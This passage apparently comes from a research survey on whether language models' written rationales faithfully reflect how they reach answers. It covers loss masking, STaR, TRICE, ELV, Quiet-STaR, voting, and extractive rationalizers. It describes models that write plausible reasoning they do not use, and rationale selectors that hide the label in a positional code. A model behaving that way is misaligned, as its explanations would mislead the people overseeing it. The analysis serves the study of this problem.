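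The second possibility is the one to worry about with an answer-only loss, because the loss acts directly on the decision and only indirectly on the text before it. But the training data don't directly train the model to ignore its reasoning, since the model reached every decision in them from the reasoning that came before it. The published scores don't show which possibility is correct, because macro-F1, the ranking measure and the frequency of reasoning could all be the same either way.

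To help find out what the training changed, a researcher could give each model the rationales the other had written. If the extra speaking then appeared in the untrained model and disappeared from the masked one, the training changed what the model writes. If the masked model still spoke more, the training changed how the model gets from the reasoning to the decision.

Mendi and Bent tested other models for faithfulness, but none of those tests, in the main text or the appendices, covers the masked model. They measured how often the masked model reasoned, how good its decisions were and, for one mixture, how well it ranked the moments, so it is unknown whether its rationales became more or less faithful.

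### Keeping the reasoning from disappearing

Twist and colleagues studied a more basic problem: a reasoning model can stop writing any reasoning after fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers. They count reasoning as valid if it is complete, is not empty and can be separated from the answer. They state that valid reasoning need not be faithful, correct or useful.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response had an explanation and an answer but no separate reasoning block. One condition used these responses unchanged. The other two added an empty reasoning block, which was counted in the loss in one condition and masked in the other. These two conditions use identical text, so they differ only in whether the empty block counts toward the loss.

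The table shows the percentage of responses with valid reasoning before and after training, averaged over two training runs. Each figure comes from 256 test questions, either chemistry questions or grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

| Model and test | Before | No block | Empty block in the loss | Empty block masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
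| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 57.4 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 61.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.6 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 98.4 | 96.3 | 60.2 | 99.8 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 93.8 | 58.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 99.6 | 44.9 | 79.7 | 69.3 |

On chemistry, the loss on a few tokens determined whether Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B reasoned at all. When the loss included the empty reasoning block, both models learned to write an empty block every time. Masking the block kept valid reasoning at or above its original level.

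The other two models don't show this benefit. Llama-R1-8B kept more valid reasoning on chemistry with the block in the loss (70.9%) than with the block masked (61.7%), and Olmo-3-7B did the same on GSM8K (79.7% and 69.3%). The margins of error overlap, so masking may not have done harm, but it didn't help. Masking looks much better when compared with these models' default format, which has no block. On chemistry, Llama-R1-8B's valid reasoning rises from 0.2% to 61.7%, but inserting the empty block achieved that gain without masking.

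Masking the question as well as the block did not change the overall pattern. It raised Olmo-3-7B's rate on chemistry to 71.3% but lowered its rate on GSM8K to 52.5%. Many of this model's failures involved reasoning that it began but never finished, which masking an empty block does not address.

Twist and colleagues also ran smaller checks, with one training run each. They found that masking preserved reasoning in the larger Qwen3-14B, and in most tests of Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on mathematics or code.

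### Reasoning that is present but perhaps unused

These results concern whether models still write out their reasoning after fine-tuning, and the training method gives some reason to doubt that they use it. The reasoning block in every training example is empty, so the model learns to explain and answer without prior reasoning. At test time, it writes a full chain of thought before answering, which it did not do in fine-tuning. It may use that reasoning as it did before fine-tuning, or it may ignore it and answer the way it learned to during fine-tuning. Mendi and Bent avoided this mismatch by putting real reasoning in the context.

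The chemistry scores suggest that the reasoning added little to accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of the questions correctly after it had learned to write empty reasoning blocks, and 42.8% after masked training. The difference comes from responses that the masked model never finished. It produced valid reasoning 81.4% of the time and was right in 52.5% of those cases, which accounts for essentially all of its correct answers (0.814 × 0.525 ≈ 0.427). That 52.5% is about the same as the accuracy of the version that wrote no reasoning, though the two figures cover different sets of questions. A model that can answer this well without reasoning might have little need for the reasoning it writes, but only a test that changes the reasoning could show whether the model ignores it.

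Llama-R1-8B's results on GSM8K show that a high survival rate does not guarantee accurate answers. After masked training, the model produced valid reasoning for every question, up from 93.8%, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 71.7%. Either the reasoning got worse or the answers stopped following it. Masking was probably not the cause, since accuracy was 70.1% when the reasoning block was included in the loss.

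Twist and colleagues checked the quality of the reasoning in one case, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini check 100 valid chains of thought written before fine-tuning and 100 written afterwards, and it judged 94% of the first set and 92% of the second correct. This indicates that the reasoning that survived fine-tuning was still mathematically sound, but, as they point out, it does not establish that the reasoning produced the answers.

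### Full and answer-only loss on filler

Baherwani and colleagues kept the text before the answer the same and changed only its loss, a comparison the other studies lack. However, that text was filler with no content, so the comparison is of limited use for judging faithfulness.

The researchers tested whether Qwen3-235B could learn to benefit from filler the way Claude Opus 4.5 does. The training responses came from Opus 4.5, and each had either the numbers from 1 to 100 or a row of ellipses before the answer to an arithmetic problem. The loss was computed on the whole response in some runs and only on the answer in others. The researchers also varied whether the training set included all the problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler.

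In every configuration, Qwen3-235B became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. Baherwani and colleagues explain that whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its hidden states, so copying the tokens does not transfer it.

That is a good explanation of why the full loss failed, but it doesn't cover the answer-only loss, which didn't train the model to copy the filler. Its failure is mild evidence that masked training does not easily turn the rationale's positions into hidden working space. The evidence is only mild because they don't report separate scores for each configuration, and because the filler's content was of no use to the model. The words of a real rationale stay in the context when they are masked from the loss, so the model can still learn to read them.

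### Text can change without any loss of its own

Their reinforcement-learning experiments give more direct evidence about masking. The model wrote its own filler and then an answer. The training signal applied only to the tokens from the word "Answer" onwards, so the filler's tokens had zero weight, like those of a masked rationale.

The model's choice of filler still changed dramatically. On multiplication problems, it began with examples of 17 kinds of filler and within about 30 training steps had settled on words from the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Training didn't reward these tokens directly, so the change must have come through the weights and hidden states that the filler shares with the answer. A masked rationale could change in the same way.

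Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model learns useful kinds of filler because the choice of filler affects the probability of a correct answer. But when filler has zero weight in the loss, helpful choices get no direct reinforcement, and the results fit undirected drift at least as well. NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the original model but lowered it by 1.7 points after the training on multiplication. In a test with 10,000 problems, random numbers as filler made no significant difference to accuracy (73.62% with them and 73.19% without).

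Masking therefore can't be relied on to keep a model's way of explaining itself unchanged. The model in this experiment could choose among meaningless sequences, which presumably drift more easily than reasoning that has to make sense. Mendi and Bent report that reasoning survived at the same rate throughout training, but its content could still have changed a lot.

### Masking the answer instead

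In the mirror image of masked-rationale training, the explanation counts towards the loss and the answer does not. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, trained ten open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters this way. The models answer first and explain afterwards, and the loss is

−Σ log p(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and cᵢ is the i-th token of the explanation. In the notation of Camburu and colleagues, this is predict-then-explain training with the label's weight α set to zero.

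The training set had about 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each model wrote justifications for the problems, given the correct answers, and then trained on what it had written. This worked better than training on a stronger model's justifications. Mistral-Small's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 45.17% with its own justifications and 36.40% with the stronger model's.

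The models' answers improved even though the training loss did not include them. The trained models beat ordinary direct answering in 91% of the 90 combinations of model and test. Part of this gain comes from the prompt, which asks for an answer followed by a justification and helps even untrained models. Training improved on the prompt alone in 73% of combinations. The largest gain was for Gemma-3-12B on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, where accuracy was 16.04% with direct answering, 17.16% with the prompt and 24.63% after training. In other cases, training lowered accuracy. Ministral-3-8B scored 37.98% on GPQA with the prompt and 35.51% after training, which is below its score with direct answering.

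Training on explanations improved the answers that come before them. The answer tokens have no loss, so the improvement must have come from changes to shared weights. The filler experiment showed the same effect, since training on answers changed what a model wrote before them.

Sin and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that because a language model partly prepares for later tokens while it processes earlier ones, the need to justify an answer might shape the computation that produces it. If so, the answer and the explanation would share some processing, which would be a good sign for faithfulness. In support, they found that asking untrained models for a justification raised accuracy more than asking for a summary or a statement of confidence. On GPQA, average accuracy was 35.88%, 32.59% and 34.53% respectively.

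A simpler explanation for the effect of training is that 3,500 worked solutions teach a model some mathematics, wherever the solutions appear. The gains on science questions are some evidence against this, but they could also reflect general practice in careful reasoning. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on both the answer and the justification, so they cannot show what masking the answer contributed.

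They also do not include a test of faithfulness, and the training data give reason for concern. The model wrote each justification with the correct answer in front of it, but Sin and colleagues asked for formal, proof-like text and discarded justifications that took the answer for granted, so the remaining text reads as a derivation. At test time, the trained model has to answer a competition problem without any written working, and then tends to present a proof. If the answer is wrong, the model has still learned only to argue for whatever answer is in its context. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about a similar situation, in which training makes explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful.

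### Masked text that is wrong on purpose

Some training methods mask text so that the model can read it without learning to write it. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) teach models to answer a mathematics problem, criticise the answer and revise it if necessary. When the first answer in a training example is wrong, they keep it in the context but mask it from the loss, while the critique and the revised answer still count.

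The examples from Han and colleagues show the model what to do after bad reasoning, which the filtered data of Mendi and Bent do not. The model has to say what was wrong before it changes course, so the text explains the change. Placing a wrong rationale directly before a right answer would instead teach the model to override what it had written without comment, and a reader would see reasons for one answer followed by a different answer.

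The model's critiques may not be what causes its revisions. A teacher model wrote the critiques used in training, and the loss trains the model to imitate them, so the usual doubts about joint supervision apply to them. After this stage of training alone, average accuracy fell for both Qwen models tested and rose for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the stage changes the format, the data and the loss together, it is impossible to tell how much masking contributed to either result.

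### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments changes only the loss weight of a meaningful rationale and then measures faithfulness. Baherwani and colleagues varied the loss but used meaningless text, and Twist and colleagues varied it on an empty block. Mendi and Bent used real reasoning and had suitable tests, but kept the loss on the decision and varied the context.

Their set-up would need only one more version of the model, trained on the same filtered reasoning but with the reasoning tokens included in the loss. The versions would have to match in learning rate, number of training steps and total weight on the decision. Each would also need several training runs, because the filler control's results varied so much across their reinforcement-learning runs with the same reward.

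The two versions would probably reason about equally often. Masked training already preserved reasoning in 99% of cases, and a loss on the model's own successful reasoning would also encourage it to keep reasoning. The versions would differ in whether training directly favours the kinds of rationale that had led to correct decisions. To test the effect on faithfulness, researchers would have to replace each version's rationales and see which decisions change, and also check whether the original rationales name the parts of the conversation that mattered.

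## Summing over rationales as latent variables

Training on the marginal likelihood acts directly on rationales, favouring those that help the model reach the right answer, so it is not a kind of loss masking, although it also avoids training the model to copy human rationales. Most papers on it measured only accuracy, and the few that evaluated the explanations mostly relied on human judgments.

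### Why the sum has to be estimated

The sum in the marginal likelihood has far too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of only 50 tokens, and the model would have to score each one.

A researcher can easily estimate the sum by sampling rationales from the model and averaging the answer's probability after each. The gradient is harder to estimate because it is an average over the posterior, the distribution of rationales among correct responses. A model that writes from left to right can't sample from the posterior directly, because it generates the rationale before the answer. Rejection sampling gets around this by discarding rationales that lead to a wrong answer, but if the model is right only 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average for each rationale it keeps.

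The main methods get round this in different ways. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) filters the model's own rationales and retrains on those that led to the correct answer. TRICE (Phan and colleagues) keeps one such rationale in memory for each question. ELV, introduced in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020), trains a separate model to write explanations given the answer. Quiet-STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) does without the posterior and rewards the model for short thoughts that help it predict text.

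| Method | Who writes the rationales | Does the writer see the answer? | What the training acts on | What keeps the text readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | the model | only after it has failed | rationale and answer | a few worked examples in the prompt |
| TRICE | the model | only for the first rationale, on some tasks | rationale, including the line that states the answer | a prompt with examples, and frozen weights |
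| ELV | a separate model | yes | explanations in one model, labels in the other | human explanations |
| Quiet-STaR | the model, after every token | no | the thoughts and the text after them | nothing explicit |

### Filtering and retraining

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) starts from a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples with rationales. The model answers every question in the style of the examples, always choosing its most likely next token. Zelikman and colleagues keep the responses that end with the correct answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and have the new model answer the questions again. They repeat this until accuracy stops rising.

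The loss covers both the rationale and the answer, so this is Mendi and Bent's filter without the mask. It approximates outcome-only reinforcement learning, because a response with a wrong answer would earn no reward and contribute nothing to the gradient.

The filter checks only the answer, so it also keeps bad rationales that reached the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, always getting those right, and picks at random on the rest. With five choices, it guesses correctly on another 12% of questions, so 23% of the rationales that pass the filter are bad. With two choices, the figure is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues say the method has trouble with yes-or-no decisions for this reason, and that filtering out bad reasoning there is an open problem. They also found that sampling with more randomness produced more correct answers from incorrect reasoning.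 In arithmetic, the working that the model learned to write from such samples became meaningless.

STaR used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. On CommonsenseQA, the model's accuracy was 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. On GSM8K, the figures were 5.8% and 10.7%.

To judge the explanations, Zelikman and colleagues took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. Twenty crowd workers each ranked rationales for ten of these questions by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the one from before training (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human explanation from CoS-E (p < 0.001). These rankings measure plausibility. The CoS-E explanations are also easy to improve on, since many are careless,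 and Zelikman and colleagues don't take the result as a sign that STaR's rationales are human-level.

Some rationales that ended in correct answers contained no argument. A common pattern was to state that the answer must have the property in the question, that one choice has it, and that this choice is therefore the answer. Other rationales were on topic but didn't support the conclusion. Filtering for correct answers can't remove such rationales, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce them.

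STaR is still used as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as putting accuracy first, often making calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) much worse. Calibration is different from faithfulness, but a filter on correct answers protects neither.

### Keeping a rationale in memory

TRICE stores one rationale for each question. At each training step, the model writes a new rationale without seeing the answer, and this replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the stored rationale. Each replacement is a fresh draw from the posterior, since the model wrote it without the answer and still got the question right. Stored rationales go out of date as the model changes, but less so when the model is often right, because it then replaces them more often.

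This is a simple case of Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which samples from distributions that are hard to sample from directly by repeatedly proposing a change and accepting or rejecting it. When the answer's probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, the chance of accepting a new rationale is the smaller of 1 and a(new)/a(stored). For example, a new rationale that makes the answer half as likely as the stored one does has a 50% chance of replacing it.

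Phan and colleagues also learn from failures, using a control variate, which is a quantity that averages zero and is subtracted from an estimate to make it less noisy. The average of ∇log π(z) over the model's own rationales is zero, so they subtract β ∇log π(new), where β is the model's estimated rate of correct answers. Suppose β is 0.9. When the new rationale is correct, training raises its probability with a weight of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When it is wrong, training raises the stored rationale's probability with a weight of 1 and lowers the new one's with a weight of 0.9. As the model improves, β rises, so the model learns mostly from its rare mistakes.

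They tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, training only a set of vectors placed before the question and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage accuracy on GSM8K and the average across the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. For the columns marked "vote", they sampled 40 responses and took the most common answer.

| Training | GSM8K | GSM8K, vote | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard, vote |
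|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 19.4 | – | 70.4 | – |
| Human rationales | 58.6 | 73.8 | – | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 |

Rationales chosen for their usefulness led to much better results on GSM8K than human-written ones, but TRICE itself may not be the reason. Phan and colleagues write that TRICE outperformed rejection sampling on both sets of tasks, but rejection sampling did better in their GSM8K results.

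STaR did worst of the methods that train on the model's own rationales. It trains for many steps on a fixed set of rationales, and on 19 of the 27 tasks it had nearly memorised the set by the end. It also ended up with no valid rationale for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

These scores all measure accuracy, and Phan and colleagues state that they did not formally evaluate the reasoning. Still, the scores offer some evidence about causal faithfulness. On GSM8K, training on answers alone reached only 19.4%, so it is hard to see how the model could reach 74.7% without using the steps it writes. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap was only 2.4 percentage points, so most of the answers there might not need a rationale.

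### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

Phan and colleagues assume that the rationale determines the answer, arguing that a good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer. If the reasoning itself determined the answer in this way, every answer would be causally faithful.

But the assumption holds only because they count the last line, which states the answer, as part of the rationale. Call the reasoning r and the last line f. Then

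log π(z) = log p(r|x) + log p(f|x,r)

The last term is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after reading the question and the reasoning, so it acts as an answer loss. The model can still see the question when it writes the answer, so like other models it can ignore the reasoning. Masking the loss on r and keeping it on f would turn this into masked-rationale training.

In one example from the TRICE paper, the model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. The question says that loquats are the cheapest of three fruits and that plums cost less than apples. The trained model wrote "Apples cost more than plums, but less than loquat" and then answered that plums are the second-most expensive. That answer is correct, but in the order the model had stated, apples would be second. TRICE treats the response as a success and makes all of it more likely, including the step from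 the reasoning to an answer that contradicts it.

Wrong reasoning can also be faithful. In a puzzle about the lengths of surnames, the model used five letters for the name Grey, which has four, and later failed to add two letters back. The errors cancelled out and it reached the correct answer, 7. The answer follows from the written steps, so the model may well have used them. Judging rationales only by their correctness would put both examples in the same category, although they differ in whether the answer follows from the steps, which matters for causal faithfulness.

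Phan and colleagues found right answers with bad reasoning much less often on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, because a number is harder to guess than one of a few options. They give no rates. Measuring how often the last line follows from the reasoning would require changing the reasoning and letting the model write the last line again, as in the tests by Lanham and colleagues.

In ELV and Quiet-STaR, the model that makes the prediction receives the original text alongside any explanation, so it can give the answer a high probability whatever the explanation contains. A pipeline that hides the question from that model would force the answer to depend on the rationale, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy.

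### Writers that see the answer

A natural way to find rationales for hard questions is to show the model the answer. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues do this when the model has failed to answer correctly. They mark the correct option in the prompt and ask for a rationale again, a step they call rationalization. One question in their example prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. When they turn the model's new rationale into a training example, they remove the mark, as if the model had found the answer by itself.

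The model therefore learns from arguments written to support a conclusion the writer already had. At test time it has no marked answer, but it has been trained to write reasons that fit a conclusion already chosen. If it learns to pick an answer early and then justify it, its rationale will leave out whatever led it to that answer. This would reduce explanatory faithfulness, though causal faithfulness might survive, since the final answer could still depend on the text.

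How serious this was in STaR is unknown. On CommonsenseQA, about one in ten of the training rationales came from marked questions, and adding them raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, such rationales made up less than 2% of the total, and adding them raised accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues could have tested for the problem, since they had models trained with and without this step, but they compared only accuracy.

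In principle, weighting the rationales can correct for a writer who sees the answer. If this writer produces rationale z with probability q(z), the rationale's weight should be proportional to π(z) a(z) / q(z). In the stick example, if the writer produces the specific and the vague rationale equally often, the weights are 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36 and 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64, which restores the posterior shares. A rationale that the model would almost never write without seeing the answer gets a weight near zero. STaR omits this correction and trains on a rationalized response like any other.

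The correction is difficult to apply. When Phan and colleagues tried it with reweighted wake-sleep, which also trains the writer, the writer's rationales sometimes shrank to nothing. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, and most ratios are slightly below one, so training favoured shorter and shorter rationales. If each ratio were 0.98, a rationale of 10 tokens would have a weight of 0.82 and one of 100 tokens a weight of 0.13.

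With careful tuning they could sometimes avoid this, but then the writer learned to write the same reasoning the model would have written, right or wrong, and add the correct answer at the end. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. The writer calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the answer as 70,000, which is correct but doesn't follow from the calculation. The model, which wasn't given the answer, made the same mistake and answered −10,000. In one run, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the writer and the model was 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer, so access to the answer had hardly changed the writer's reasoning.

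This is strong evidence that a writer with access to the answer doesn't have to reason towards it. TRICE limits the risk by using such a writer only to fill the memory at the start. Once the model solves a question by itself, its own rationale replaces the first one. But on questions it never solves, the first rationale stays in memory and training keeps using it. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues didn't show the writer the answer even at the start, since showing it had led to slower training and worse results.

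ELV depends on a writer that sees the answer throughout. It uses variational expectation-maximisation, which alternates between improving an approximation to the posterior and improving the predictor. Zhou and colleagues had between 70 and 203 human explanations for each of four datasets, which cover relations between named things and opinions in reviews. Their method takes two steps in turn:

- The writer reads a sentence and its correct label and learns to explain the label. Where a human explanation exists, the writer learns to reproduce it. Elsewhere, it learns to favour explanations that help the predictor reach the label.
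- The predictor then learns to choose the label from the sentence and a set of explanations, while the writer stays fixed.

At test time, the writer has no label to work from. Zhou and colleagues found that explanations written without a label were often irrelevant or misleading, so they instead give the predictor retrieved explanations of similar sentences (ten in their experiments). After the predictor chooses a label, the writer generates a new explanation for it. The user sees this explanation, but it can't have caused the prediction because the predictor never receives it.

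One restaurant review said the service was awful because the staff were overwhelmed. The model labelled the opinion about the staff as negative and explained that the word "unbearable" occurs within three words after "staff", but the review doesn't contain that word.

Zhou and colleagues asked five graduate students to rate explanations for 100 restaurant reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. The students also rated explanations from a model of the same type trained only to imitate the human explanations.

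| Rating | Imitation only | ELV |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to understand the prediction | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Factually correct | 3.94 | 4.20 |
| True of the sentence | 3.14 | 3.51 |

The students' agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the explanations are relevant to the model's decision-making, but the students saw only the sentence, the predicted label and the explanation, so they could not check this. The ratings suggest that training for usefulness can make explanations more plausible than imitation alone does, at least when human examples are scarce.

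They also replaced 80% of the words in the retrieved explanations with random words. The score on restaurant reviews fell from 77.8 to 73.2, so the predictor was sensitive to the explanations it read. But a predictor that used no explanations scored 75.4, so some of the drop must come from the disruption caused by the random words. The test also doesn't involve the explanation shown to the user.

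A NeurIPS reviewer of *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020) made much the same objection. The reviewer had expected the prediction to pass through the final explanation, and concluded that ELV was a clever way to improve a classifier with similar examples rather than a way to explain one. The reviewer illustrated the danger with the sentence "if anything here is wonderful, its food sure isn't". A user who had seen the model explain a positive label by the word "wonderful" near "food" would expect another positive label, but a good model would give a negative one. The reviewer wanted the predictor to use only the explanation shown to the user, ideally without reading the sentence.

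That seems right to me as a standard for causal faithfulness, though the poor explanations ELV produced without a label suggest that meeting it would have reduced accuracy a good deal. Zhou and colleagues accept part of the criticism in their paper. They warn that the writer can produce whatever explanation seems to fit the predicted label, but argue that this is less of a problem in ELV because the predictor trains on the writer's explanations.

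### Rewarding thoughts that help

The lower bound on the marginal likelihood does not require the posterior, because it averages over rationales that the model generates without the answer. Tang and colleagues use the simplest form of this bound, but they also describe a version in which a separate generator is given the answer. One part of the gradient then trains the generator by something like reinforcement learning, and the other trains the model by something like ordinary fine-tuning on the generator's rationales. The second part brings back the risk in STaR's rationalization, since the model learns to imitate rationales that were generated from the answer.

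*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) presents a related method, LaTRO, which treats reasoning as a sample from a latent distribution and has the model reward its own rationales, without outside feedback or a separate reward model. The paper reports gains on mathematics and science problems over both the original models and supervised fine-tuning. Those gains are in task performance, and a model that scores its own rationales might reward text that helps it for reasons a reader couldn't see.

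Quiet-STaR applies the idea to ordinary text instead of questions. After every token of a web page, the model generates a short thought between two special markers, without access to the text that follows. Zelikman and colleagues sample several thoughts at each position and reward those that make the real continuation more likely than the average sampled thought does. They don't penalize thoughts that do worse, because training was more stable without the penalty.

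Training Mistral 7B this way on mathematical web pages raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, without any training on either test. The thoughts made little difference for most tokens, and the gains came from the tokens that were hardest to predict.

The model combines the predictions it makes with and without the thought, and a small network called the mixing head sets the weight of each. When Zelikman and colleagues removed this network and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its test scores did not improve.

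One would expect this result from the preference for answers that don't vary with the rationale. *RLP* (2025), which trains a model to think before it predicts each token, proves the condition behind this preference and gives a predictor that ignores its thoughts as one case that meets it. The result in Quiet-STaR may also have a simpler cause. New thoughts are unlike the model's training text, so at first they make its predictions worse, and ignoring them is the fastest remedy. Zelikman and colleagues describe the result in an appendix without giving figures, so it is hard to tell the two causes apart.

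The mixing head keeps thoughts from making predictions worse, but a reader has to check a thought's weight to know whether it affected the prediction. A thought with a weight near zero doesn't explain the prediction, even if it sounds sensible.

Nothing in the training requires thoughts to be readable. Zelikman and colleagues expect them to be at least partly readable, because the model that writes them was trained on human language. Some are recognisable as reasoning, such as a fragment about the reaction that forms magnesium nitride, which helped the model predict that the next step was to heat the metal. Others are close to a draft of the next few words, which helps the prediction without giving a reason for it. Before "trickiest for students", the thought was "in some sense - to be the more difficult". Zelikman and colleagues state that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning reflects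 the model's internal processing, and that it is unclear what the rationales are good for beyond better predictions.

Some newer work keeps the latent variable but drops the text. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with a short series of vectors, and uses written reasoning only during training, to shape them. This saves computing time but leaves the user with no rationale to read.

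### An answer that rests on many rationales

Researchers can also sum over rationales when the model is in use. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples many responses to a question and takes the most common answer. (Parcalabescu and Frank measure a different kind of self-consistency.) Phan and colleagues point out that this vote estimates which answer has the highest marginal probability.

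Voting often helps accuracy, but it makes the final answer harder to explain. Suppose 40 responses give 16 votes for A, 13 for B and 11 for C. A user who asks why the model chose A might get one of the 16 rationales for A, but that rationale explains only its own vote, not the result. If it had led to B instead, A would still have won by 15 votes to 14. So a test that alters a single rationale would find no effect on the final answer, even if every vote followed entirely from its own rationale.

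The problem is worse if the 16 rationales disagree with each other. Seven might cite one fact, six another, and three might contain an error that happens to point to A. The accurate explanation is then the whole tally, including the reasons for B and C. Choosing the best-looking rationale for the winning answer selects for plausibility. In the stick example, 64% of the correct answer's probability came through the vague rationale, so a developer who showed users the specific one because it reads better would hide the source of most of the answer's support.

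An influence can also affect the vote without showing up in any one response. Suppose a hint in the question raises the expected share of votes for A from 30% to 40%. Out of 40 votes, that is four more for A on average, which could easily decide the result. The hint may not have changed any single response in a recognisable way, and every rationale might give other reasons. To detect the influence, someone would have to sample the votes again without the hint and compare the totals.

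How much this matters depends on how much the responses agree. If 38 out of 40 reach the same answer for the same reason, one rationale represents them well. The alternative is to use a single response, which would lower TRICE's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 74.7%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points, so there is little reason to vote there. A single response's rationale isn't necessarily faithful either, but it could at least be the basis of that response's answer.

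Training on the marginal likelihood doesn't create this problem by itself. The sum is in the training objective, but the trained model can still write one rationale and answer from it. ELV has the problem because its predictor averages over the retrieved explanations before choosing a label. Quiet-STaR has it in an extreme form. Zelikman and colleagues had their model write eight solutions to each of 128 GSM8K questions, with a hidden thought before each token, and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 40.6% without the hidden thoughts. A complete account of one of those answers would have to cover all eight solutions and the hidden thought before every token in them.

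## When text is trained only through its usefulness

Training on the marginal likelihood favours rationales that help a model answer, but it doesn't require the words to keep their ordinary meaning. Two older lines of research studied systems with the same problem. In one, a model picks words from its input as the reasons for a prediction. In the other, agents exchange messages in a shared language and train only on whether they succeed at a task. The early networks were tiny by current standards, so their scores are only of historical interest, but researchers were still working on both problems in 2025 and 2026.

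### Picking words as reasons

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a text classifier out of two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words. A predictor then sees only those words and predicts the label. The picked words form an extractive rationale, which the model copies from its input instead of writing. The two networks train together on one loss:

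prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words picked) + λ₂ × (number of switches between picking and skipping)

The second term keeps rationales short and the third favours whole phrases. The selector has no labels for which words to pick, so it samples a few selections for each text, and training shifts probability towards those with a low loss. Lei and colleagues describe the rationale as a latent variable, and the selector's training signal has the same form as the score-function term in the lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

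"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested its method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the model picked came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention. This measure checks only which sentence each word came from, so a full stop from the right sentence would presumably count too.

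The design seems to guarantee causal faithfulness, because the predictor sees nothing except the rationale.

### How a selection becomes a code

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that the selector can reveal the label through which words it picks, regardless of their meaning. In their simplest example, it picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. Blanks replace the other words, so the predictor can tell the label from the picked word's position.

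Given the review "Lovely bottle, but the beer looks like swamp water", the selector classifies it as negative and selects "Lovely". The predictor then predicts "negative" because the selected word is in first position. The prediction is correct and depends wholly on the rationale, since selecting "water" instead would reverse it. But a reader would conclude that the model treated "Lovely" as a criticism.

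The selector and predictor can arrive at such a code by accident. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain full stops and commas, so the presence of either mark doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pick a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. The predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.6 after a full stop and 0.4 after a comma. For a positive review, the loss is then 0.51 if the selector picks the full stop and 0.92 if it picks the comma. The selector therefore moves towards full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. This makes the predictor more confident, which widens the gap in loss further. Words such as "gross" would also lower the loss, so this outcome isn't inevitable, but once the code works, switching to better words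 would reduce the loss only slightly.

Penalising length makes this worse. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the input fully determines the label, selecting a single input feature can be enough to encode it. If the loss also penalises longer selections, a one-word code gets a lower loss than a longer selection of real evidence.

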